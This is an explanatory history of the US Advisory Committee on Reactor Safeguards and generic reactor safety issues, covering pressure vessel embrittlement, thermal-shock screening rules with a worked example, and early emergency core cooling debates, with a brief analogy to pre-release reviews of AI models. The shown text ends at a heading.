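# Generic reactor safety issues, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and safety problems shared by many AI models

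## How reactors were licensed and what the advisory committee did

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that reviews the safety of nuclear reactors for the United States government. It advised the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. The committee gives its opinion in formal letters, which neither the regulator nor a utility has to follow. In the 1960s, its members found that some problems they raised about one plant also applied to the next, and to plants already running. Safety problems common to one type of reactor, or to all reactors, became known as generic issues. Because the licensing system dealt with one plant at a time, the same problem could come up in review after review without being resolved.

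### Heat, decay heat and the barriers

Nearly all of these plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The core holds pellets of uranium fuel. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Water flowing through the core carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam forms in the reactor itself. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and its heat boils water in a separate circuit. Control rods containing boron or cadmium absorb neutrons, and pushing them all in quickly (a "scram") stops the fission.

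A reactor keeps producing heat after its control rods shut it down, because the fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, are radioactive and continue to decay. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation that the NRC sponsored, puts this decay heat at about 7 percent of the previous power at the moment of shutdown, when it is highest. Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant of the 1960s, produced 1,600 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat at shutdown would be about 112 megawatts. Without water to remove it, that much heat can damage a core and perhaps melt it. This is why there was concern about a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break lets the cooling water escape and, in the worst case, the core could overheat within seconds.

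Several things stand between the fission products and the public:

- The cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel pellets, holds in most fission products as long as it stays intact.
- The pressure vessel is the thick steel vessel that contains the core and its water.
- The emergency core cooling system consists of pumps, tanks and pipes that put water back on the core after a loss of coolant, by spraying it, flooding it or injecting water into the vessel.
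- The containment is a steel and concrete building, as much as twenty storeys high, that surrounds the reactor and is meant to trap whatever gets out of it.

Early regulators had also relied on distance from populated areas, but utilities wanted sites closer to their customers, so safety came to depend more on the equipment. Much of it could not be fully tested, because nobody could stage a severe accident in a working plant to see whether the containment held. Engineers tested materials, ran small-scale experiments and used judgement for the rest. Clifford Beck, a senior regulatory official, told Congress that no one expected a serious release of radioactivity, but no one could "say with full certainty that it will not occur".

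### Two licences, four bodies

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating licence to run it. Construction could therefore start before all the technical questions were answered. To get the permit, the utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant safely, but it did not need a complete design of the safety systems. This was practical when the technology was new, but it also meant that a question could still be unanswered years later, when the utility had already spent most of the money for the plant.

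Four bodies took part in licensing decisions. Five commissioners, appointed by the president, ran the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The regulatory staff worked under them and did the main review. In 1964 the staff had 339 people in an agency of about 7,000, and only 32 of its engineers reviewed reactor applications. The advisory committee did its own review alongside the staff's. A licensing board of three, usually one hearing examiner and two technical experts, held a public hearing on each construction permit. Congress had set up these boards in 1962.

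Walker describes how licensing worked in 1964. The utility first talked informally with the staff about possible sites, then filed an application with a preliminary report on the plant's hazards. The staff reviewed the site, design calculations, containment and safety systems, usually found gaps, and held meetings until the utility and the manufacturer had filled them. The committee received the application at the same time as the staff and passed it to a subcommittee, which questioned the staff and the applicant before the full committee met and wrote its letter. The staff's safety evaluation and the committee's letter were the basic evidence at the hearing. If the board approved and the commissioners did not object, the utility received its permit. Before the plant could operate, the staff and committee reviewed it again using a final hazards report, but a second hearing took place only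 if the commissioners ordered one.

The hearing was a limited test because the staff and the applicant appeared on the same side. No utility went to a hearing if the staff opposed its application. In 1965 a panel led by the lawyer William Mitchell urged that the hearing boards stop repeating the technical review. Most of the panel's members worked for or advised the nuclear industry. The commissioners accepted the recommendation for uncontested cases, and in those cases the committee became the only body besides the staff that did its own review of the engineering.

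### A committee that could only advise

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission formed a Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller, who later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". A second panel, on reactor sites, followed in 1950, and the commission merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in July 1953.

The advisory committee's legal standing came out of a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) recounts the dispute from the congressional record. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a sodium-cooled reactor far more advanced than the water-cooled plants. The advisory committee reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to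 the public. The commissioners voted three to one to issue a "conditional" permit anyway. They refused to give the advisory committee's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to their congressional oversight committee only if it was kept secret.

Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the committee a statutory body and required it to review every application for a power reactor licence. The law also made the committee's reports public, except where they contained classified information. The commission had objected that publication would make committee members less candid, but congressional staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would change their findings because others could read them. The law gave the committee no veto. The commissioners could still have approved the Detroit reactor under it, but the committee's objections would have been public.

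The committee's advice mattered in good part because a critical letter went into the hearing record, where opponents of a plant could use it. A utility with money at stake often found it easier to change the design than to argue. In 1959 the committee declined to call a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one. The committee's 1964 review of the Connecticut Yankee plant is more interesting here because it affected many plants. It raised the danger that pressure might eject a control rod from the core, and manufacturers changed the designs of large water-cooled reactors generally.

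The committee had up to fifteen part-time members, who served four-year terms. The commission appointed them, mostly from universities and national laboratories, and excluded current employees of the nuclear industry. They favoured nuclear power, as the commission did, but their jobs did not depend on its rapid growth. They elected their own chairman and set their own agenda. In the 1960s the full committee met for about three days a month. By the 2020s it held about ten full meetings and fifty subcommittee meetings a year (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2023). Its letter reports give the committee's collective opinion, and members who strongly disagree can add their own views. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) contains more than 1,000 of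 these reports, some on particular plants and the others on generic subjects. In the foreword, the chairman, David Ward, acknowledged that a few "may have been unwise, and better forgotten or rescinded".

The industry sometimes objected to the committee's role. The Mitchell panel wanted the committee to choose which plants to review, so that it would not act as "a second regulatory staff". When Congressman Craig Hosmer proposed to an industry audience in 1968, half in jest, that Congress abolish the committee, he got a standing ovation. It is hard to say how much delay the committee caused in those years. For the eight combined construction and operating licences that the NRC has issued since 2000, Bowen and colleagues find that the wait for the committee's report took up about 3 percent of the total time. They also cite the committee's own count for 2023, which showed that the NRC had fully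 adopted, or was going to adopt, about 85 percent of the committee's recommendations. Both figures come from a period when staff and committee had decades of experience with water-cooled reactors, so they are weak evidence about the 1960s.

By then the commission was drawing steady criticism for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Its officials had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing in 1975, and the committee moved to the new agency with its duties unchanged. When the staff and the committee disagree, the NRC's commissioners decide.

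The committee's freedom to take up generic issues has narrowed. In 2023, Emche and colleagues wrote that one of its four main purposes was to start its own reviews of generic matters. An executive order of May 2025 cut its functions to the minimum that the statute requires. NRC's chart of those duties, *ACRS Review Under Atomic Energy Act*, now treats a newly discovered issue with generic implications as a matter for "exceptional cases".

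### Why plants came up one at a time

The law tied reviews to applications, but there were also engineering reasons to review each plant separately. By 1966, four manufacturers were selling water-cooled reactors with different safety systems, and each site had its own geology, weather and neighbours. There were also few written standards to judge a plant against. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023) describes how the early reviews relied on the experience and judgement of the staff and the committee. The commission had drafted general design criteria by 1965 but did not add them to its regulations until February 1971.

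Above all, the plants kept getting bigger. Manufacturers went from designs of 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000, while the plants in operation produced 200 or less. They called this "design by extrapolation", and it had seemed to work for coal-fired stations. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Oyster Creek, at 515 megawatts, was a large plant when its owner ordered it in 1963. By the time it began commercial operation in 1969, the commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

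In those conditions, standard requirements would have been partly guesswork, so it was sensible, though slow, to examine each plant closely. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, and that by 1970 an average construction permit took the staff more than eighteen months. The staff spent some of that time on questions that had already come up in earlier reviews. The committee began to look for other ways to handle such questions, first with a general letter on pressure vessels in 1965 and then, from 1972, with a running list of generic items.

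### What settles a generic issue

The NRC's *Appendix G*, an account of its procedures, later defined a generic safety issue more formally as a safety concern that could affect the design, construction or operation of all plants, several plants or one class of plants, and that may call for new requirements or guidance. An unresolved safety issue is more serious. It raises important questions about whether existing requirements are adequate, has no final resolution yet, and involves conditions unlikely to be acceptable over the life of the affected plants.

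The regulator has a range of instruments for dealing with such an issue, and they differ a good deal in force:

- A regulation, which the NRC adopts through rulemaking, binds every plant it covers.
- A regulatory guide describes a way of meeting a regulation that the staff will accept. A utility can propose another way.
- The Standard Review Plan is the staff's manual for reviewing applications, so a change to it mostly affects plants still to come.
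- Generic letters and bulletins go to many plant owners at once and ask for information or action. The NRC uses bulletins for more urgent matters.
- An order binds the owner it names, and the NRC can use one when it cannot wait for a rule.
- Engineering societies write industry codes, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' rules for pressure vessels. A code becomes compulsory when the NRC adopts it in a regulation.

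The commissioners can also issue a policy statement, and NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Generic Issues Program* adds voluntary action by the industry.

Any new requirement for an existing plant is a backfit. Under the procedures in force from 1983 to 1999, the NRC imposed a backfit regardless of cost if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. If protection was already adequate and the backfit would only improve it, the staff first had to consider nine factors listed in the regulations.

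The NRC counted an issue as resolved once it had set a requirement, issued guidance, or documented a decision that no change was necessary. Owners then normally had up to three years to alter their plants, so an issue could be resolved before any affected reactor had been changed.

Developers and public bodies now review AI models much as the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed reactors, one at a time and usually before release. The models are becoming more capable faster than people are gaining experience with them. Some of the safety problems reviewers find are common to many models or lie in the tests themselves. Reviewers therefore face the same question the advisory committee did, which is who should settle a problem that no single review can.

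## Pressure vessel integrity

The committee's general letter of 1965 concerned the pressure vessel around the core. A plant has spare pumps but only one vessel, and emergency cooling water is of little use if the vessel cannot hold it around the fuel. Engineers designed containments on the assumption that a vessel would never burst. The committee agreed that a burst was very unlikely, but it asked for better-made vessels and for plants that could cope if one did burst. Over the next few years, vessels improved a good deal, but the work on coping with a burst made almost no progress.

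### How a thick steel vessel can break

According to Walker, vessel walls in the 1960s were three to ten inches thick. The vessel supported the water supply pipes and the control rod drive mechanisms, so a large rupture could drain the coolant and disable safety equipment at the same time. Committee members also worried that if the bolts holding down the vessel's lid, or head, came loose, the bolts or even the head might fly through the containment wall.

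Warm vessel steel is ductile. The metal around the tip of a crack stretches and absorbs energy, and a crack tends to leak before the vessel breaks. Cold steel can be brittle, and a crack can then run through the wall. In *Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels*, a draft report he wrote as a member of the committee, Bender (1982) explains the difference in terms of fracture toughness, the steel's capacity to absorb energy as it deforms. Toughness stays low in cold steel (the "lower shelf"), climbs as the steel warms, and levels off in hot steel (the "upper shelf"). Claims that a vessel is safe generally depend on keeping its steel on the upper shelf.

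Whether a crack grows depends on a quantity called the stress intensity. For a crack through a plate under tension it is

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the plate and a is half the length of the crack. The crack starts to grow when K exceeds the toughness of the steel around its tip. It stops if it runs into steel that is tough enough to arrest it. Take a stress of 40,000 pounds per square inch and a crack two inches long, so that a is one inch. K is then about 71, in the units engineers use (thousands of pounds per square inch, times the square root of an inch). Bender's reference value for toughness is 200, so in steel that tough the crack stays where it is. If cold had brought the toughness down to 50, the same crack under the same stress would run. A vessel therefore breaks in a brittle way only when a flaw, a high stress and low toughness occur in the same place.

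Radiation raises the temperature at which the steel changes from brittle to tough. Fast neutrons from the core displace atoms in the steel and help copper gather into tiny clusters, and both changes make the steel harder to deform. Engineers track the shift with a reference temperature, RT<sub>NDT</sub> ("nil-ductility transition"). To follow its rise, they strike notched bars of the steel at different temperatures and measure how much energy each bar absorbs. The shift grows with the fluence, which is the number of fast neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre over the vessel's life.

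Copper makes the shift larger. Fabricators of early vessels used copper-coated welding rod, which according to Bender left 0.1 to 0.35 percent copper in the welds. Even a badly embrittled vessel is still tough at normal operating temperature, but it becomes dangerous if it cools sharply while under pressure.

### Dresden 2 and the letter of 24 November 1965

In early 1965 most reactor experts thought a gross failure of a vessel was not credible. Large steel pressure vessels had a good fifty-year record, and in 1963 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a code for nuclear ones. C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the committee, questioned that confidence in a talk that April. He pointed out that owners of ordinary vessels had inspected them regularly and repaired the flaws they found, and that nobody was doing this for reactor vessels. Research on how radiation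 affects metals had only recently begun. Some tests in the United States and Britain indicated that under certain conditions a vessel might break rapidly even at operating temperature.

The committee had to decide what to do about this when Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, applied to build a second reactor at its Dresden site. At 715 megawatts of electricity, Dresden 2 would be much larger than any plant licensed before it. The site was rural, about fourteen miles from Joliet and forty from Chicago, but several members saw the design as a possible prototype for plants in cities, so they concentrated on the vessel. David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, asked the utility and General Electric, which would build the reactor, what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A General Electric representative replied that the containment could withstand a partial break but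 not "a complete break".

The members disagreed about whether such a break could happen and whether it should affect the permit. After long discussion, they all accepted a compromise. The committee approved Dresden 2 and wrote separately about vessels in general to Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The general letter is dated 24 November 1965, and NRC's index *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* gives the same date for the committee's report on Dresden 2. The approval meant that one applicant did not have to wait until the general question about vessels was resolved. With the letter, the committee warned manufacturers and utilities that they could not cite Dresden 2 as a precedent for building similar reactors near cities. But the letter placed no condition on any plant, and its effect would depend on the commission and the industry.

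The letter itself, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), is barely more than a page long. In it the committee first pointed out the assumption behind containment design, that a sudden large rupture of the vessel was "incredible", and then made two requests:

- Make failure less likely. The industry and the commission should improve the analysis of stresses, the inspection of vessels both during fabrication and in service, and the means of judging how the brittle temperature and any flaws would change over a vessel's life.
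- Limit the consequences of a failure. Designers should find ways for the containment to withstand the pressure and any flying pieces, and for core cooling to work even though the vessel had moved and ruptured. If they could not rule out a breach of the containment, they should provide some other means of preventing a large uncontrolled release of radioactivity.

The committee repeated that it saw no undue hazard to the public. But it argued that as reactors became more numerous and more powerful, and were built closer to cities, it would become "desirable, even prudent" to build such protection into many of them.

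### The replies

When the commission published the letter, it attached a statement of its own, which according to Walker it had never done before. It promised that its safety research committee would give the recommendations prompt attention. Until then, it said it would establish the safety of each reactor by "thorough and detailed analysis and evaluation on a case-by-case basis". This did not really address the advisory committee's concern. Someone reviewing a single application can check whether a vessel complies with the code, but cannot easily find out whether the code is good enough for thicker walls and decades of radiation.

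Industry spokesmen were more hostile. They told the trade press that the committee was raising theoretical questions with an academic flavour. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," one complained. The complaint had some merit, since the committee had cited no failed vessel, presented no calculation, and itself called the probability very low. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed the industry had reduced the possibility of a massive failure to zero. That claim was no better supported, because no vessel of the new size had yet operated.

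A few weeks later the commissioners and regulatory staff discussed the letter with the committee. The commissioners were concerned about pending applications and about keeping nuclear plants competitive with coal. The committee did not want to halt licensing, and it thought the cost of better inspection would be bearable. Nobody could say what new designs would cost without doing the research. The committee thought those designs mattered most for reactors in populated areas. The regulatory staff objected that any safety requirement they set for a city plant would have to apply to every plant.

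### Better vessels, and no plan for a broken one

In early 1966 the advisory committee approved two more plants in fairly isolated places without asking for new design features, but it pressed harder on fabrication and inspection. Informal appeals to the industry got little response. The ASME's committee on nuclear vessels agreed to review its code, but nobody knew how long that would take, so the advisory committee asked the regulatory staff to set stricter standards of their own.

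The staff did so, although the commission usually left such detail to outside engineering bodies. With help from the committee, the commission's reactor development division and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they wrote criteria for designing, fabricating, inspecting and testing vessels, and issued them for comment in August 1967. Each reactor owner was also to employ a qualified representative to ensure the work was done properly. The criteria were formally only guidance, but the magazine *Nuclear Industry* said they would almost certainly become requirements. Experts convened by a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, called some of them impossible to meet with current technology. The ASME's spokesmen found them too detailed for a code, but the society eventually adopted a number of them. Meanwhile the staff used individual licence reviews to apply these general criteria, which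 no single review could have produced. They asked each applicant to explain how it would follow the criteria, and warned that they would check whether a plant's layout allowed inspectors to examine the vessel for cracks.

By July 1968 the committee was satisfied with much of this. It was then reviewing Commonwealth Edison's two Zion reactors, planned for a relatively populous area, and in a draft letter to Seaborg it welcomed "substantial progress" in design, fabrication and inspection. Members still wanted better methods of remote inspection and more research on embrittlement and on vessel walls ten to fourteen inches thick.

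They found much less progress on protecting the public if a vessel broke. The draft said that sites with substantially more people around them would need substantial additional measures. The committee never sent it, and Walker could not discover why, but Okrent made the same point in comments he added to the Zion report. By then the committee had turned its attention to another way the containment could fail, a core meltdown after a loss of coolant.

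The request for better fabrication and inspection succeeded because it meant doing existing work more carefully, and there was already a code, a body to revise it and applicants who needed approval. The request for protection against a burst vessel did not succeed, and the committee kept approving plants without it. Somebody would have had to invent and pay for a new kind of containment to guard against an event that the committee itself called very unlikely.

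### Estimating the chance of failure

In 1974 the committee published its own study of vessel integrity, known by its report number, WASH-1285. As Bender summarises it, the committee put the probability of a "disruptive failure" at less than one in a million per reactor-year. The chance of a failure too severe for the plant's safety systems was lower still. The estimate applied to vessels that fabricators had built to the ASME code and that owners inspected under it, and it depended on several premises:

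- Fabricators knew the strength and toughness of their steels and welds, and followed well-defined practices.
- Engineers understood radiation damage well enough to estimate it conservatively.
- Inspectors could find a significant flaw before it grew to a dangerous size.
- Operators could keep the vessel on the upper shelf whenever the stresses might matter.
- If radiation made a vessel doubtful, its owner could restore the toughness by annealing it, which meant heating it to about 750°F.

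No operating record could have established a figure that low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was no higher than one in a million per year would take three million vessel-years without a failure, which a hundred reactors would need 30,000 years to accumulate. Analysts therefore used other evidence. The AEC's *Technical report on analysis of pressure vessel statistics* (1974) drew on vessels in coal, oil and gas plants, which do not suffer neutron damage. *Optimization of Inservice Inspection of Pressure Vessels*, a Savannah River report of the mid-1970s, cited estimates of no more than one failure in 100,000 to one in a million vessel-years, but these were for cracks that grow through repeated loading. The committee's number is best read as an engineering judgement that was valid only while its premises held.

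Inspection had at least become routine by then. In July 1974 the committee reviewed the results of that year's ultrasonic examination of a vessel in service, in its *Report on Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Unit 1*. Bender was still cautious about how much such examinations could find. Engineers had been content to detect flaws about an inch deep, and there was some debate about whether inspectors could reliably do even that. Smaller flaws near the inner surface might matter for thermal shock.

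### Thermal shock

In 1978, an incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California cast doubt on the premise about temperature. After the reactor shut down, cold feedwater flowed at full capacity into a steam generator, which sharply cooled the reactor's own water and the vessel wall. Meanwhile, high-pressure injection pumps kept the system pressurised. Engineers call this combination pressurised thermal shock.

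Cooling puts the inner surface in tension because the hot steel behind it keeps it from shrinking. The pressure adds more tension. The steel at the inner surface is also the coldest and has received the most neutrons, so it is least tough where the stress is highest. A crack that starts there moves outward into warmer, less damaged steel, which may stop it. In a normal shutdown, operators avoid the problem by cooling the plant at no more than about 100°F per hour.

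Rancho Seco's vessel was too new to break because it had not yet received enough neutrons to make it brittle. A disruptive fracture would also have needed a large enough flaw, in the wrong place and at the wrong angle, in steel that had cooled below the upper shelf. Bender reports that many experts therefore doubted that thermal shock was a serious concern if operators were careful. Their argument was fair for any one event at any one plant, but older vessels with copper-rich welds were becoming more brittle every year, so a thermal shock that was harmless in 1978 might be dangerous later.

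The committee already had vessel failure by thermal shock on its list of generic items. In *Status of Generic Items*, a memorandum to the members, Major (1980) judged the toughness of vessels still adequate but recommended another look at older ones nearing the end of their specified lives. In March 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked the committee to critique the staff's programme on thermal shock before the staff finalised their plan. Palladino had been a member of the committee during the Dresden 2 review and had argued then that, if vessel failure was credible, even remote plants needed much better information on large vessels. In a draft that was part of the response, Bender estimated that the reference temperature would rise by less than 15°F a year even on pessimistic assumptions. Owners could do little to slow the rise within a year or two, but over a longer period they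 could rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reached the vessel wall.

### The screening rule and a worked example

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on thermal shock in pressurised-water reactors, section 50.61 of its regulations. The version in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*) requires each owner to calculate the reference temperature, RT<sub>PTS</sub>, that every plate, forging and weld around the core will have reached when the licence expires. The limit is 270°F (132°C) for plates, forgings and lengthwise welds, and 300°F (149°C) for welds that run around the vessel. One reason for the difference is that pressure in a cylinder stresses the wall twice as much around its circumference as along its length, so it opens a lengthwise crack more readily.

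The calculation has three parts:

RT<sub>PTS</sub> = initial reference temperature + margin + shift

The shift is CF × f<sup>(0.28 − 0.10 log f)</sup>, where f is the fluence in units of 10<sup>19</sup> neutrons per square centimetre and CF is a "chemistry factor" that the rule tabulates for each combination of copper and nickel. The margin, which allows for uncertainty, is 2√(σ<sub>U</sub>² + σ<sub>Δ</sub>²), where σ<sub>U</sub> is the standard deviation of the initial temperature and σ<sub>Δ</sub> is that of the shift.

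Suppose a lengthwise weld contains 0.25 percent copper and 0.60 percent nickel, and its fabricator used a flux called Linde 80. Nobody measured its initial temperature, so the owner uses the rule's generic value of 0°F with a standard deviation of 17°F. The standard deviation of the shift is 28°F for welds. The margin is then 2√(17² + 28²), or about 66°F, and the table gives a chemistry factor of 176°F. If the weld receives neutrons at a steady rate and reaches a fluence of 2.0 after sixty years, the results are:

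| Years of operation | Fluence (10<sup>19</sup> per cm²) | Shift (°F) | Reference temperature with margin (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 156 | 222 |
| 40 | 1.33 | 190 | 256 |
| 54 | 1.80 | 204 | 270 |
| 60 | 2.00 | 209 | 275 |

This weld passes with 14°F to spare under a forty-year licence but fails by 5°F under a sixty-year one. A weld running around the vessel with the same figures would pass in both cases. If the weld contained 0.05 percent copper instead of 0.25, the sixty-year result would fall from 275°F to about 146°F.

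Plants also keep capsules of vessel steel inside the reactor and periodically withdraw them for testing. If the results are consistent enough, the rule halves the standard deviation of the shift. For this weld, results that confirmed the tabulated chemistry factor would lower the sixty-year figure to about 253°F, back under the limit. If the results showed that the steel was worse than the table predicted, the owner would have to use the higher value.

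The limit is a screening value, so reaching it does not mean that a vessel is about to break. An owner who expects a vessel to exceed the limit must first take any reasonably practicable steps to reduce the neutrons reaching its wall. If those steps are not enough, the owner must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel would pass the limit, and the NRC may then approve further operation case by case. The last resort is annealing. The rule thus sets a general threshold for concern and leaves the few vessels that reach it to individual review.

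In January 2010 the NRC added section 50.61a, an alternative that plants may use if their construction permits were issued before February of that year. The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) described the analyses behind the older limits as "unnecessarily conservative". The alternative limits are less strict overall, but to use them an owner must inspect the vessel and show that it has few enough flaws. For example, the eCFR text allows one flaw between 0.425 and 0.475 inches deep in every 1,000 inches of weld, and none deeper. The temperature limits also depend on wall thickness. For a lengthwise weld, the limit is 269°F in a wall up to 9.5 inches thick and 222°F in the thickest walls. These limits can't be compared directly with the older rule's 270°F, because the alternative uses a different formula for the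 shift and does not add the margin. If an inspection finds too many flaws, the owner must show by analysis that a crack would go through the wall less than once in a million reactor-years.

Few plants have needed either route. Around 2013, NRC staff projected that no operating vessel would exceed the older limits within a forty-year licence, and that five would within sixty years.

### Embrittlement in 2025 and 2026

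The remaining problem is at high fluence, in plants meant to run much longer than their designers planned. The shift formula dates from guidance of May 1988, and NRC staff use it for the temperature and pressure limits of normal operation as well as for thermal shock. The predicted shift levels off as fluence rises. In the example, the last twenty years add only 19°F. If the steel embrittles faster than that, the formula makes the owner overconfident in the vessel. Test capsules should reveal the error, but some plants have repeatedly delayed withdrawing theirs. In slides, NRC staff judge the existing regulations sufficient for now. They are not concerned about plants whose test data already cover their end-of-licence fluence, or whose fluence will stay below about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

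In March 2022 the staff asked the commissioners for permission to start a rulemaking that would require more testing and correct the formula for the most heavily exposed vessels. *Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019* (2022) records that the chairman, Christopher Hanson, voted in favour that October. The last vote in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) is from July 2025, so permission to begin took more than three years. The commissioners asked the staff not to limit owners to a single formula, and to explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data to supplement future testing. Also in 2025, the NRC denied the reactor developer NuScale's 2019 petition for an *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels*.

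The staff released a white paper with preliminary technical views on 2 June 2026. Two weeks later, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026) reported that the rulemaking still had no schedule and would have to fit around other high-priority rules. One of these is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It would revisit how long renewed licences can run, and longer operation exposes the vessel steel to more neutrons. The NRC scheduled a public meeting for 17 November on new embrittlement formulas, direct measurement of toughness and more flexible testing programmes (*RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation*, 2026).

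## Emergency core cooling

In 1966 the committee turned its attention from the pressure vessel to the core inside it. Regulators had long known that a core could melt if it lost its coolant, but they were confident that the containment of the small 1950s plants would hold even then. They were less sure about the larger plants that utilities were now ordering. Public safety came to depend on preventing a melt with emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in an accident. Engineers relied on computer calculations to show that these systems would work. In late 1970 a few small experiments contradicted the calculations, which raised doubts about the safety of every large plant at once.

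### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

Two applications in the summer of 1966 looked routine. Commonwealth Edison wanted a third reactor at Dresden, identical to the one the committee had approved the year before. According to Walker, committee member Theos Thompson expected it to give them "a very easy time". Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, wanted a second reactor at Indian Point. The commission had already accepted that site, but the new unit, at 916 megawatts, would be three times the size of the old one.

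Then members asked what a melted core would do to the containment, and neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. If emergency cooling failed after a large pipe broke, molten fuel might melt through the bottom of the vessel and then through the concrete under the containment, a sequence engineers called the "China syndrome". The fuel might also react with water and cause a steam explosion, or give off substances that could explode. The containment of a large plant was less likely to survive because a large reactor produced more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion, so there was less space to absorb the heat and pressure.

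Nobody had a proven way to stop molten fuel. General Electric added a core flooding system to the spray and injection systems it had already planned. Westinghouse, which would build Indian Point 2, offered a water-cooled "core catcher" to intercept fuel that melted through the vessel, but the company also relied mainly on flooding the core before anything melted.

The members disagreed about whether that was enough. They settled the matter as they had for Dresden 2, by approving both plants and planning a general letter. By mid-August Okrent, who now chaired the committee, had drafted it with Palladino and Harry Monson, a nuclear engineer at Argonne. They wanted the commission to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a plant to withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. They hoped for "a high state of development" within two years.

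The committee never sent this letter. The commissioners had complained that the 1965 letter surprised them, so the committee showed the new draft to Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, who passed it on to them. On 8 September they asked the committee to withhold it. Indian Point 2 already had some opponents, and the commissioners feared that the public would misunderstand. Seaborg also worried about the effect on the industry, and proposed that a task force study the subject first. Several members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would follow. The committee agreed to withhold the letter, partly because it liked the idea of a task force and partly because it did not want the industry to think it capricious. In October it sent Seaborg a list of the research it wanted, with core melting and emergency cooling at the top.

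Unlike Dresden 2, these plants went ahead without a public warning, and the public heard nothing official about the problem for another year.

That same October, fuel did melt in the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, the plant whose disputed permit had led Congress to make the committee a statutory body. Two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after pieces of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. The designers had installed the zirconium to spread out molten fuel in an accident. Little radioactivity escaped from the core. The reactor was too different from water-cooled ones for the accident to settle anything about Dresden or Indian Point, but it did show that a safety feature could cause an accident.

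### The Ergen task force

Price chose William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and former committee member, to lead the task force. Six of the other members came from the industry, and five from national laboratories and research institutions that the commission funded. The commission wanted a report in about two months, but it took a year. Ergen warned the committee in December 1966 that a group with this membership might produce a report that was "too optimistic". He and a minority of the members considered writing a dissent because they thought many of the conclusions were judgements rather than established facts. They dropped the idea after the others agreed to revisions. The commission then asked for further changes to stress how unlikely a severe accident was.

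The task force analyzed the worst case, a "double-ended" break, in which the largest cooling pipe breaks completely and water pours from both ends. It concluded that without effective emergency cooling, the core would probably melt and penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. This was the first official public acknowledgement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach a containment. But the task force found that existing emergency cooling was reliable enough to prevent a melt. It recommended more research on emergency cooling and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on the committee's main question, whether a plant could be designed to survive a melted core.

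The commission published the report in October 1967 as quietly as it could. It chose the least informative of several draft press releases, which mentioned no findings. It also withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to find. The regulatory staff mostly agreed with the task force but told the committee that the test data were not yet good enough to leave little or no doubt about emergency cooling. The committee was more disappointed. In February 1968 it told Seaborg that the report contained little on new designs and again asked for a vigorous research programme.

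The report had said little about the danger from the zirconium cladding, which reacts with steam at temperatures well below its melting point. The reaction releases heat, which makes the core harder to cool, and hydrogen, which can burn or explode. It also makes the cladding brittle. If the cladding shattered, the fuel could collapse into a heap that water could not get through. In February 1968 Joseph Lieberman, who ran the commission's safety research, told colleagues that the margin in existing designs was "not large, at best", because the designers had assumed that the core would keep its shape.

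### The missing test

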